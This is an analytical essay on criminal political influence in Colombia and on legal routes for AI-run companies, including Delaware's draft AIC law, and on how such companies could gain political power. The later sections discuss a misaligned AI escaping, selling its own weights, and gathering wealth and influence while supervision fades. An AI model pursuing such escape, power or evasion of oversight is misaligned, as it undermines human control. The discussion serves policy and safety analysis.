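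The brothers who ran the Cali cartel, Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, relied more on bribery. They also owned real companies, including a drugstore chain that undercut its competitors by up to 30 percent and laundered drug money. By 1994 they wanted to surrender in return for mild sentences and a guarantee against extradition, so they looked for a friendly president.

The campaign treasurer for Ernesto Samper, the Liberal candidate, later said that about $1 million of drug money came in before the first round of voting and about $5 million before the runoff, for which the brothers received a signed list of planned expenses. Samper won the runoff in June 1994 by about two percentage points. Two days later a tape surfaced on which the brothers apparently discussed finding another $3.75 million for him (Los Angeles Times, *Drug Money Allegation Dogs Colombia's President-Elect*). The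 son of one of the brothers later put the total at $10 million (Alsema 2013, *Cali Cartel gave $10M to Samper's presidential campaign*). The US Drug Enforcement Administration estimated the cartel's revenue at $7 billion a year at its height, so the $6 million the treasurer described was less than eight hours' revenue.

Colombia's prosecutor general formally accused Samper in February 1996. Samper said he hadn't known about the money. The House of Representatives cleared him that June by 111 votes to 43, when drug money had compromised a number of legislators. Samper finished his term. His former defense minister, Fernando Botero, went to prison.

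The United States was harder to satisfy. In March 1996 it declared that Colombia was not cooperating in the fight against drugs, which cut off military aid and government support for American trade and investment there. It repeated the finding in 1997. In July 1996 it canceled Samper's visa under a law against people who knowingly help traffickers, according to the Associated Press article *Colombian President Stripped Of His U.S. Visa*. But it kept paying for antidrug work in Colombia and kept Colombia's tariff preferences in place.

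It is hard to say what the brothers got for their $6 million. Samper's police arrested both of them within about a year of his inauguration. They received sentences of ten and nine years, which the US government considered suspiciously short. Colombia also did not respond to an American request to extradite four of the cartel's leaders. This outcome was close to the deal the brothers had wanted. But the extradition ban predated Samper's presidency, and the previous government had already let major traffickers off with as little as three years.

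Even the ban on extradition did not last. In April 1997 Samper, under American pressure, urged Congress to lift it, and in December Congress did, but only for crimes committed from then on. Colombia extradited the brothers in 2004 and 2005 for later trafficking. They pleaded guilty in the United States and received 30-year sentences.

A politician who takes criminal money can break the deal, as Betancur allegedly did, and the criminals can't sue. Lawful donors can't either, but someone who has made a secret illegal payment can threaten to reveal it. In 1996, when a member of Congress was preparing a debate on whether the brothers had influenced a vote from prison, they sent the member a copy of the member's own letter thanking another trafficker for campaign money. Coinbase could not threaten to reveal a donation that is already on the public record.

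### Why threats make bribes cheaper

Colombian officials who fought the drug trade often received the message "plata o plomo?", meaning "silver or lead?": a bribe or a bullet. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, turned this choice into a model. An official earns a wage *w*. Doing the criminals a favor costs the official *c*, which covers guilt and the risk of getting caught. The criminals offer a bribe *b* and threaten a punishment *p* for refusing. The official accepts if

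*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*, or more simply *b* ≥ *c* − *p*.

The wage cancels out, and the smallest bribe that works is the cost of the favor minus the threat.

Suppose the official earns $50,000 and puts the cost of the favor at $100,000. A group that can only pay has to offer $100,000. A group that can also make a believable threat, one the official would pay $70,000 to escape, has to offer only $30,000. The official then ends up $20,000 down whether they accept ($50,000 + $30,000 − $100,000) or refuse ($50,000 − $70,000). Without the threat, the official would have ended up with $50,000 either way.

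Threats also make more favors worth buying. If one official in ten always refuses, the group carries out one punishment for every nine bribes it pays. If each punishment costs $90,000, this adds $10,000 to the cost of each favor. The group can then profit from any favor worth more than $40,000, while a group without gunmen profits only from those worth more than $100,000. So the model predicts smaller bribes but more corruption. It also predicts less able officials, because people with good alternatives will avoid a job that leaves even corrupt officials worse off.

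Dal Bó and colleagues count lawsuits, smear campaigns and negative advertising as threats, as well as violence, so their model also applies to Fairshake's attack ads, although being shot is a much more severe threat (a larger *p*). In 2002 a guerrilla group, the FARC, ordered 463 Colombian mayors to resign. Two months later, 222 had resigned and two were dead.

Later evidence from Italy fits the model reasonably well. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) found that better-paid politicians did more to prevent corruption in public contracts and also suffered more criminal violence. A higher salary gives an official more to lose from getting caught, which raises *c*, and criminals then use threats to offset part of that increase.

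For the same reason, the sums paid in Colombia are a poor guide to what criminal money can buy by itself. People who took bribes complied in large part out of fear, so a $30,000 bribe may look cheaper than lobbying because its price leaves out the threat of violence.

### Paramilitaries and elections

Landowners and traffickers also financed right-wing paramilitary groups to fight left-wing guerrillas. Most of these groups joined a national federation, the AUC, in 1997. In 2001, in the village of Santa Fe de Ralito, its leaders and politicians signed a secret pact to "refound" the country, and the groups began to deliver votes. In one town, a commander put the councilors' names in a bag and said he would draw two and kill them if his candidate lost.

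In *The Monopoly of Violence*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos measured how paramilitaries affected elections between 1991 and 2006. They counted paramilitary attacks per 1,000 inhabitants in each municipality from 1997 to 2001, then compared the Senate vote for new parties in the most affected quarter of municipalities with the vote in the rest. These parties were outside the traditional Liberals and Conservatives, and many had paramilitary links. Before 2001 they did no better where paramilitaries were strong, after controlling for other differences between municipalities. In 2002 they gained about 12 percentage points more in those places than elsewhere, and in 2006 about 8 points more.

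The presidential vote shifted too. Álvaro Uribe, a conservative whose policies the paramilitaries liked, won in 2002 and again in 2006. Between 1998 and 2006, the winning candidate's share of the vote rose about 6 percentage points more in paramilitary areas than elsewhere.

This gave politicians a reason to leave armed groups alone. Suppose a group delivers 70 percent of a town's vote to a president who would otherwise get 40 percent there. The president would lose 30 points in that town by driving the group out, but none in a town that would have voted 70 percent for the president anyway. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore expected paramilitaries to survive longest where Uribe did well in 2002 but the conservative candidate had done badly in 1998. They found this pattern, though it weakened after they adjusted for the municipalities' other characteristics. They do not claim that Uribe had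 any formal alliance with the paramilitaries, and he later extradited 14 paramilitary leaders.

It is harder to rule out that voters in these areas simply moved to the right, but a change of opinion would not explain why senators who drew more of their votes from paramilitary areas were also more likely to be arrested for paramilitary links. By May 2009 Colombian courts had found 11 members of Congress guilty, 36 were in detention and 39 were under investigation. Together they made up almost a third of the legislature. Mario Uribe, a senator and the president's cousin, was among those arrested, and the Supreme Court convicted him in 2011. Rubio puts the number of legislators prosecuted at nearly a hundred.

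### What the criminals got and how long they kept it

| What they obtained | Who obtained it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A shared seat in Congress | Escobar | Less than two years |
| A constitutional ban on extradition | Both cartels | 1991 to 1997, and permanently for earlier crimes |
| A president whose campaign they had helped fund | Cali cartel | 1994 to 1998, with both brothers in prison from 1995 |
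| Votes for allied candidates | Paramilitaries | At least the 2002 and 2006 elections |
| A 2005 law limiting sentences for serious crimes to eight years | Paramilitaries | Courts tightened it from 2006 |

The criminals had to keep most of their influence secret. The Cali brothers could not send a lobbyist to argue openly against extradition for the cartel, so they used a journalist as a go-between. The cartels' lack of registered lobbyists proves little, since Colombia did not require lobbyists to register. Their isolation abroad is better evidence. By September 1997 the US Treasury had listed 482 people and companies with Colombian addresses as traffickers or their fronts, frozen their American assets and forbidden Americans to do business with them. Spain's invitation to Escobar came before the newspaper exposed him.

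Where institutions are weak enough, even criminals whom everybody recognizes can obtain public contracts, the benefit that usually requires the closest vetting. Rubio quotes an account of paramilitary warlords who "managed to keep several government contracts" and controlled oil royalties, parts of the health system and the collection of gambling taxes. They probably worked through allies and front companies, but they still got the money. An official who owes an election to a warlord is unlikely to investigate that warlord's integrity.

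Bavaria, Colombia's dominant brewer, is a rough lawful counterpart to the cartels. It blocked higher beer taxes for decades with a large team of lobbyists and, by Rubio's account, important members of Congress on its payroll. Some of its methods were questionable, but its product was legal, and it kept its influence far longer than either cartel did. It lost that influence only after a multinational bought it and international rules on political funding applied.

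Colombia was an unusually easy place to buy politicians. It had no law on party finance until 1985, the council that enforced the law had little money or power, and politicians had worked with smugglers since the early nineteenth century. Acemoglu and colleagues are cautious about applying their results elsewhere, but they see similar bargains in southern Italy and in the American South before the 1960s. In southern Italy, the Mafia delivered votes to the Christian Democrats. In the American South, white politicians kept control by force and traded their votes in Congress in return for being left alone. In all these places, somebody could coerce voters and get away with it. Where police and courts can protect officials, *p* shrinks and the risk of getting caught pushes *c* up, so a criminal who has only money must pay much more for the same favor.

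## Companies run by AI: the Delaware proposal and its predecessors

Unlike Colombia's traffickers, who could own property, including a drugstore chain, an AI can't own property, hold a bank account or give to a campaign in its own name, because US law does not treat it as a person. But the law does treat a company as a person, so an AI that ran one could do most of these things through the company. How much it could do depends on where the law requires a human being.

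In an AI-run company, an AI makes the daily decisions, but a human or a human-owned entity owns the company and can intervene. In an AI-controlled company, an AI makes the decisions without effective human supervision, regardless of who legally owns the company.

### Companies with no owner

Most schemes start from the limited liability company (LLC), which shields its owners, called members, from its debts. LLC law leaves most questions of management to an operating agreement that the members write. Corporations are less promising because Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, requires their directors to be natural persons (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026, *How to Count AIs*).

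In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern relied on that freedom to argue that software could already run a company with no human in it. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides, and then resigns. Under a model statute that many states have copied, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without members, but Bayern read this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. If he is right, the company keeps its property and goes on making contracts as the program directs.

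Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted the argument and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that such companies would do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to imprison would help most. They could hide that software ran them, because American states mostly don't know who controls the companies they register. A single state could not easily ban them, because a company can move its registration to another state, and states compete for the fees.

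The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that Bayern had misread the statutes, which assume throughout that an LLC has members. A judge faced with an ownerless company would probably find a reason to dissolve it. Bayern and several colleagues also described a fallback in which two LLCs own each other, so each always has a member. No court is known to have ruled on either arrangement.

LoPucki's prediction about crime is also open to doubt. A criminal can already hide behind a shell company with a human front, and a memberless LLC with no human managers would struggle to open a bank account, because the bank has to identify the people who own and manage it. It could hold cryptocurrency instead. The point about states competing for fees looks stronger now that Delaware has a proposal.

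*Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) reports that John Nay, the founder of Norm Ai, co-wrote a 2023 paper in *Science* arguing that nothing in several states' laws clearly stops an AI from running a company. But a law that doesn't clearly forbid something may not clearly allow it either, and anyone who relied on the gap would risk a lawsuit.

### A-corps

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, two law professors and a philosopher, want AI-run companies because they think the companies would make AIs easier to hold to account, which is nearly the opposite of LoPucki's worry. In their opening example, set in 2030, somebody asks an AI to speed up a home internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult AIs from several other companies. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through a defense contractor's. Some of the AIs no longer exist, the others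 deny responsibility, and it isn't clear how many were involved.

The proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation," or A-corp. Identifiable humans would have to own it. The owner would give a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, and the law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. The manager could pass limited powers to other AIs, perhaps letting one sign purchase orders but not borrow money. Anyone harmed could then trace the action to the company and its owners.

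The rest of the argument is more speculative. Whatever goals AIs have, they need money and computing power to pursue them, and they would hold both in an A-corp. A manager would therefore have a strong reason to give powers only to AIs that shared its goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would lose their assets and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with stable goals, which fines and damages could deter from breaking the law even if no AI inside them cared about it.

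This scheme might work well against fraud and hacking, provided the authorities detect them. It does nothing about political influence, because nobody can sue a company for lobbying for a bad law. An A-corp that responded perfectly to legal incentives would stop stealing but keep lobbying. The scheme could make earning money lawfully more attractive to a misaligned AI than stealing it.

The article lists "AI oligarchy" among the objections it answers, along with gradual disempowerment, the worry that humans lose control of society bit by bit as AIs take over its work. Under the proposal, humans own every A-corp, and a court can take an A-corp's assets if it breaks the law. Both features would help against a company that acted illegally. But shareholders of ordinary companies often leave decisions to managers as long as the profits arrive, and the owner of a profitable A-corp would be tempted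 to do the same. Human ownership therefore secures humans' claim to the profits more firmly than their control over how the money is used.

### A shop in San Francisco

A few AI-run businesses already exist. Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 as an experiment in how much of a retail business an AI can manage. According to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), an agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices, hires employees and writes monthly updates for the shop's blog. Andon Labs, the company behind the agent, did not need a new kind of legal entity to do this, because an ordinary company can hand its daily decisions to software and remain responsible for them.

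Quinn notes that several states have gone a little further and recognize businesses governed by software on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Wyoming has let such companies register as LLCs since 2021. These laws were designed for fixed computer code, which carries out rules that people wrote in advance, whereas an agent like Luna makes decisions that nobody specified beforehand.

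### Delaware's draft

Delaware's proposal began in a committee of the state's AI Commission. In its annual report, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) described plans for a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try something new under supervision and relaxed rules. The resulting bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is still in draft in the version dated June 2, 2026. It would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, whose manager must be an AI agent.

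An AIC would have exactly one member, either a person or an ordinary Delaware entity such as a corporation or an LLC. If it lost that member, it would have to dissolve, whatever its operating agreement said. This rule would block the route Bayern described, at least for AICs. The draft also bars an AIC from being the member of another AIC. It does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that owns a second AIC, although the officials who decide on applications could refuse such a structure.

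Under the draft, the member would have to put in enough cash to make the AIC "adequately capitalized" and add more when necessary. If the Secretary of State set the minimum capital at $1 million and an AIC owed $3 million, it would need more than $4 million in total assets, including at least $1 million in cash or something close to cash. If the AI then caused $50 million of damage, the victims could generally collect from the AIC but not from its member. The member would lose this protection by using the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or by letting it work outside its stated purpose when the member knew or should have known.

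Applicants would have to prove they had the capital, but the draft does not require them to explain where it came from. They would also have to disclose criminal convictions, civil judgments and investigations, including those of their key personnel. An applicant with stolen money and a clean record could answer truthfully. The committee could still ask for more information, and the AIC would probably need a bank.

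The AI manager would have to keep a signed record of every action. The member could read this record at any time, and the state could inspect it on request, but the member would not have to read it or approve the AI's actions in advance. The draft defines an AI agent as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention." An AIC would therefore start out as an AI-run company and could become AI-controlled if its member stopped paying attention.

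The draft includes a way to stop the AI. Applicants would have to swear that they have the technical ability to terminate the agent. The Secretary of State could suspend a test and order the company dissolved on reasonable grounds to believe it had broken the law or harmed the public. A court could also dissolve an AIC at the request of the Secretary of State, the attorney general or a creditor.

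Another provision deals with knowledge, which decides whether taking stolen money is a crime. It is unclear what a company knows when no human runs it. The draft presumes that an AIC knows any fact its AI agent holds or can derive from its training, and that the agent intended its actions and their foreseeable consequences. But this presumption applies only within the AIC law, so it would not bind a federal court trying a money laundering case.

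An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. Before dealing with a counterparty (another party to a transaction), it would have to disclose who its member was, that the test was temporary, that Delaware did not endorse it, and where to complain. The draft's definition of a counterparty includes government agencies but leaves out individuals. Read literally, this would prevent an AIC from selling to individuals, so a shop like Andon Market would not fit.

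Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close after 30 months, and the law would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators renewed it. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, hopes to make AICs permanent if the tests go well.

### Who decides, and who can watch

A committee of ten voting members would admit applicants. It would include the Secretary of State, the attorney general, the chief justice of the state's supreme court and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor would appoint four more members and the Secretary of State two. The committee could act with six votes. Because the governor also appoints the Secretary of State, the two of them would have chosen at least seven of the ten members. Applicants could not appeal a rejection, and nobody else could appeal an approval.

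Records that applicants and participants gave the state would be exempt from Delaware's public-records law, and the committee's members would have to keep them confidential. The public would still see an AIC's certificate of formation, which must name the member and describe the business. Delaware doesn't require ordinary LLCs to name their owners in their certificates. If the AIC's member was itself an LLC, though, the certificate would name that LLC but not its owners. The committee would have to publish a final report, but only after the last test had ended.

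Applicants could also ask for exemptions from Delaware's laws, regulations and licensing requirements. The agency that enforces a rule could veto an exemption from it, and criminal and consumer protection laws would always apply. Spotlight Delaware, a local news organization, reported that neither Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that proposed the bill, nor a colleague could predict which exemptions companies would request. Companies could therefore get favorable regulation lawfully by applying for it, and most of the paperwork would be confidential.

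The plan's promoters have a stake in it. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) described a public-private partnership led by Nay's company. Stan noticed that Patibanda-Sanchez would help run the sandbox and that Nay founded the firm building it. The state also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in over $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 annually. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new kind of entity would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues."

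None of this shows that the bill is bad. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that autonomous businesses are coming anyway, and that without a supervised way to operate in the United States they will move offshore or onto anonymous networks. LoPucki similarly predicted that companies would move to wherever the rules suited them, but thought this would defeat regulation. The sandbox can't settle the disagreement because joining is voluntary, and a company that wanted to hide what its AI was doing could avoid the logs and inspections by using an ordinary LLC.

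The bill's principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, compares its protection for owners with an LLC's. But the draft goes slightly further, because it protects the member of an adequately capitalized AIC from claims that the company was merely the member's instrument or agent. Such claims are among the arguments victims use to hold an owner liable.

As of November 19, 2026, nobody had introduced the bill. Legislators expect to consider it in 2027, and it would need three-fifths of each chamber because it imposes a tax. On October 26, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer to request documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026). His two main concerns are the potential for harm and a lack of transparency (House Oversight Committee, *Comer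 Investigates Potential for Harm, Lack of Transparency in Delaware Initiative*, 2026). Comer will lose the chair when Democrats take control of the House in January. His successor, Robert Garcia, has started by telling 13 allies of President Trump to preserve their records (Sprunt, *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records*, 2026), and may have less interest in investigating a Democratic governor's plan for AICs.

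### The attorney general's race

Delaware's attorney general would have one vote on the admission committee, would receive complaints about AICs, and could ask a court to dissolve them. Voters elected an attorney general in November 2026, and money linked to the AI industry went into the race during the Democratic primary.

In August a group called the Statehouse Fund started a $500,000 campaign for the incumbent, Kathy Jennings. Baker (2026), in *AI money floods into Delaware’s race for AG*, found in campaign finance records that the group had just received $525,000 from Public First Action, part of the pro-safeguards network that supported Alex Bores in New York. Anthropic, which says its gifts must not be spent on elections, reported giving Public First Action $40 million since February.

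The sum was large for Delaware, where Jennings's own campaign had spent or saved about $475,000 since January and her main challenger, Dwayne Bensing, about $125,000. The Statehouse Fund's ads praised Jennings for suing the Trump administration and, like the crypto industry's election ads, did not appear to mention the industry behind them.

Bensing accused Jennings of "cozying up" to companies she should be regulating. Jennings's campaign manager said the Statehouse Fund favored regulation and probably liked her support for guardrails on AI. Another group supporting Jennings got most of its money from Michael Houghton, a lawyer and longtime friend of hers who has done some work for OpenAI. Houghton said OpenAI had given the group nothing.

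Two months before the ads, the attorney general's office criticized this kind of independent spending in a release published by Delaware News (2026). The office blamed *Citizens United* for wrecking campaign finance laws and said that dark money groups had spent a record $1.9 billion on the 2024 elections. The ads do not make Jennings a hypocrite, because she can't legally stop an independent group from supporting her.

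Jennings won the primary easily (Bouthier, 2026, *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*). As an incumbent with the governor's support, she might well have won without the ads. No public evidence shows that the Statehouse Fund or its backers asked her for anything, or that they had a position on AICs.

Her department's record with AI companies is mixed. In 2025 she and California's attorney general approved OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company under a nonprofit parent. A year later her department served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

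### States that deny AI personhood

Other states have instead passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho denied legal personhood to AI in 2022, along with animals, natural features and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government from recognizing AI as a legal person.

These laws probably wouldn't stop an AI from running a company, because the company would be the legal person and the AI only its manager. Delaware's draft blurs this distinction slightly. It counts the AI agent as a "person" in provisions about an AIC's manager, and it binds the agent to the operating agreement. A Utah court might have to decide whether recognizing a Delaware AIC also meant recognizing its AI as a person. States usually accept companies formed under one another's laws, but none has yet had to do so for a company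 like this.

A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 addresses AI control of companies more directly. It would declare that AI systems are not persons and forbid them to own property or serve as a company's officer, director or manager. But the ban would be hard to enforce against a company that listed a human manager who did whatever the AI recommended.

### Political spending by an AI-run company

The Delaware draft does not mention lobbying, campaign contributions or any other political spending. An AIC could do whatever was "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose. A company formed to sell coding services could argue that lobbying on software regulation was convenient for that business, but it would have a harder time justifying spending on a Senate race in Ohio. If a court rejected the company's argument, it could dissolve the AIC. Most AI-run companies would be ordinary LLCs, which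 might not face even this limit.

General US law therefore applies. Congress wrote it assuming that people run companies, and it requires a human at some steps but not others.

| Step | Human the law requires | What that human has to vouch for |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a bank account | Any owner of 25 percent or more, and one person with significant responsibility for managing the company | Who they are |
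| Hiring a lobbying firm | The firm's lobbyists | The client, the issues and the sums |
| Giving to a Super PAC | The Super PAC's treasurer | That the gift appears lawful |
| Commenting on a federal rule | None | Nothing |
| Giving to a museum or charity | None | Nothing |
| Signing a federal contract | Someone with authority to bind the company | That its statements about itself are true |
| Doing classified work | A cleared senior executive and a cleared security officer | Their own trustworthiness, and control of secret material |

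An AI-run company could already hire a lobbying firm. The firm's lobbyists would have to understand the change they were asking for, but they could lobby for it and file truthful reports without knowing the AI's reasons.

The law is less clear if the AI contacts officials itself. Federal law defines a lobbyist as an individual, and an organization has to register when it employs one. A company whose AI sent thousands of personal emails to congressional offices might have no lobbyist in the legal sense, and so might not have to register. Delaware's disclosure rule wouldn't fill this gap, because a senator reading an email is not a party to a transaction. The senator would at least have a clue in the AIC's name, which would include the words "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation. Officials could also refuse to deal with software. Nobody has tested how Congress or a court would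 treat this kind of lobbying.

How election law treats a company depends partly on how the company is taxed. If an LLC has one individual owner and has not chosen to be taxed as a corporation, the FEC treats its contributions to candidates as the owner's and counts them against the owner's limits. An LLC that has chosen to be taxed as a corporation is subject to the ban on corporate contributions to candidates. Like most other companies, both kinds of LLC can still give to Super PACs or buy their own ads. An AIC would not technically be an LLC, so the FEC would have to decide which rules applied, but it currently has too few commissioners to issue a formal opinion.

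A company that buys its own ads must certify, under penalty of perjury, that it did not coordinate them with a candidate. That penalty would have little effect on a program, so the FEC would presumably insist on a human signature. The signer would need to know whether anyone had talked to the campaign, which for an AI-run company means knowing what messages the AI had sent and to whom. The requirement would act as a check on the AI if the signer read the logs, but the signer would not have to understand why the AI chose that candidate.

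The ban on foreign money also bars foreign nationals from taking part in a company's decisions about election spending, even if all the money is American. When a US company has a foreign parent, the FEC expects US citizens or permanent residents to make those decisions. An AI is neither, so an AI-run company with a foreign parent would probably need a human to decide. If the owner were American, the answer would be less clear, especially if the AI came from a Chinese developer and ran on servers abroad. The ban covers foreign people and organizations, so a court would have to decide whether using a foreign model gave its developer a part in the decision.

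Even an AI-run company's constitutional right to spend money on elections is untested. The Supreme Court protected corporate election spending in *Citizens United* partly because a corporation is an association of citizens. That reasoning applies fairly well to an AI-run company with an American owner but poorly to an LLC with no members. The Court also reasoned that the value of speech to listeners does not depend on who is speaking, which would support protecting election spending by both.

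The law hardly requires an AI-run company to involve a human when it seeks favorable regulation or public standing. Federal agencies accept comments from companies without asking who wrote them, so an AI-run company could comment on every proposed rule that affected it. California's new law on AI in public participation would not obviously affect a company that used AI to write its own comment. A museum could accept an AI-run company's gift as it would any other company's, though the museum would have to consider its own reputation.

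Government partnership requires the most from humans. An AI-run company could bid for an unclassified contract if somebody with authority signed the required statements about its owners and any convictions. That person could be liable for a false statement, so it would be unwise to sign without checking, but the checks concern the company's past, not its plans. US law clearly requires a human who is actually in charge only for classified work, and for none of the other five goods. The senior executive who needs a security clearance must have ultimate authority over the facility's operations. An AI can't get a clearance, and a figurehead who only passed on its decisions would not meet the rule as written.

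## Would an AI-controlled company gain the same influence?

US law would let an AI-controlled company try to buy most of the kinds of political influence that human companies buy, as long as a human signed some of the forms. Nobody knows how well this would work, because there is no public record of such a company trying it. The evidence is indirect and consists mostly of arguments about how a misaligned AI would get rich, comparisons with human companies, and experiments on how well AI persuades people.

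### How a misaligned AI might get rich

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) start from a familiar story. A company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars building Alice, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. Alice copies itself onto the internet, outcompetes Alpha and takes over the world. Xu and Shulman doubt this story as it stands, because Alpha would start with between 100 and a million times as many resources as the escaped copy.

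They then argue that the gap is smaller than it looks. Suppose an employee leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, one ten-thousandth of the fund's money. Even if the employee's fortune doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take 13 years. At more ordinary returns, say 10 percent a year against the fund's 5, it would take almost 200. But if the employee also knows the fund's secret trading strategies, a rival would pay for them, and they might be worth a tenth of the fund. Similarly, Alice could sell a copy of its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to Alpha's competitor, Beta.

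Xu and Shulman estimate the price at $50 billion to $1.5 trillion. The low figure assumes that a monopoly on Alice is worth $1 trillion, that competition halves this, and that Beta gets a tenth of what is left. Under their most generous assumptions (a $3 trillion monopoly and half the market for Beta), the same calculation gives $750 billion, so the top of the range looks twice as high as it should be. One reader pointed out that competition between two sellers can destroy much more than half the profit. Still, $50 billion is 200 times what crypto and AI super PACs spent on the 2026 midterms.

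Another reader, Donald Hobson, objected to comparing resources. He argued that rivals can sabotage a company, and that money that belongs to one party on paper can end up benefiting another, so a capable AI might beat a much richer opponent without matching its wealth. If Hobson is right, Alice's small start matters little. But sabotage and theft are crimes, so his objection doesn't address the influence of lawful wealth.

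Selling the weights would normally be a crime too, because they belong to Alpha. Beta would know it was buying stolen property, and Alpha could sue once a suspiciously similar product appeared. To earn money lawfully, an AI would have to sell its work instead, through a company that had paid for the right to use the model, and that would probably take longer.

Some writers on AI safety expect capable AIs to choose this slower route. They argue that people with rare skills usually get rich by selling them, since stealing means a fight and perhaps prison. Even an AI that wanted only to make paper clips could buy a great many with its earnings. If the law let it own property and make contracts, it would also have something to lose, and so less reason to hide its goals or rebel. Critics reply that such an AI would still commit any crime it expected to benefit from and get away with, and that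 it would have less to gain from trading with humans as it needed them less.

A company that gets rich by obeying the law can then lobby to change it, as human companies have done. This makes it less reassuring to treat trade as the peaceful alternative to seizing power, as people on both sides of this debate mostly do.

### Power without a plot

AI could gain political power even if no AI were trying to. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and staff the police and army. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI did most of the work, governments would depend largely on taxes on AI profits, and politicians would have a reason to protect the companies paying those taxes, even if the companies never lobbied.

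Competition would also push companies to supervise their AIs less. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to lose business to firms that let AI make faster decisions. AI-run companies could therefore become AI-controlled one by one, without anyone choosing that outcome.

This argument rests more on plausible incentives than on measurements, and the comparison with oil states has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Kulveit and colleagues identify a source of influence that lobbying and donation records would not show.

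*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 pathways by which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development (for example, by banning the largest training runs). Two of them, society's dependence on AI and the political influence of AI companies, are closely related to the influence of companies. Barnett considers the dependence difficult to reverse and the political influence reversible, although each makes the other worse. These ratings are one researcher's judgment and concern companies that humans lead. If they also hold for AI-controlled companies, a contract that an agency can't cancel is more worrying than a large donation.

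### What each kind of influence needs from people

Human-controlled companies have influenced governments in at least six ways, and each depends on particular people. An AI-controlled company might hire those people, replace them or have to do without them.

| Source of influence | People it depends on | What an AI-controlled company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Information officials need | Experts whom officials trust | Replace most of the work and hire someone to vouch for it |
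| Jobs for former officials | Officials who hope for a well-paid job | Offer the jobs |
| Campaign money | A campaign or super PAC willing to take it | Give, with a human to sign where the law requires one |
| Employees and voters in a district | Constituents who would lose their jobs | Mostly do without, or pay people it does not need |
| Dependence on a supplier | Officials with no good alternative | Supply the service with few staff, except for classified work |
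| Fear | Officials who believe a threat, and someone to carry it out | Buy attack ads lawfully, or hire criminals |

AI can already do much of the expert work. Nay (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, a few years before helping to propose Delaware's AI companies. An OpenAI model from 2022 had to judge whether a bill in Congress was relevant to a particular company. It was right 75.1 percent of the time, barely better than the 70.9 percent it would have scored by always answering no. The model also drafted a letter for a drug company, but the letter praised a bill to negotiate down drug prices. After Nay told it to pursue the company's profits while giving broader reasons in public, it wrote a letter more like a lobbyist's.

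Current models are far more capable, but their developers still hire people to lobby. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a jump in this spending in the third quarter of 2026. These companies could use their own models to draft letters and briefings for almost nothing, so they are presumably paying for something else, such as personal relationships with lawmakers. An AI-controlled company would probably have to pay for those too.

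An AI-controlled company might need human lobbyists less when dealing with agencies. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) explains that federal law focuses on the substance of distinct arguments and does not require an agency to consider how many comments it receives on a proposed rule. One excellent technical comment could therefore matter more than a million copies of a letter, and AI is well suited to writing it. Agencies are also starting to use AI in their own rulemaking. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that critics fear this will make decisions harder to explain. If software sorts or summarizes the comments, a company's AI may be writing for another AI as much as for an official.

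But officials also want some information about a company's own product, and they have to trust whoever provides it. Boeing's delegates were engineers whom the Federal Aviation Administration could question in person, and even they left out the worst test result. An agency might reasonably demand more proof from an AI that nobody supervises.

An AI-controlled company could easily offer jobs to former officials, directly or through a law firm or trade association. An official who hopes for such a job may treat the company leniently even if no one has mentioned a job, but only if they expect the company to still exist when they leave office.

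Campaign donations from an AI-controlled company should work about as well as any other company's, because money buys the same things whoever earned it. The threat behind the donations may not, because it works only if lawmakers know who is making it. A company known to be controlled by an AI would give its targets a strong campaign issue, as the Senate candidate "Data Center Darline" found with a much weaker link to AI. If the company hid behind a dark money nonprofit, it could still buy the ads, but lawmakers would not know whom to fear.

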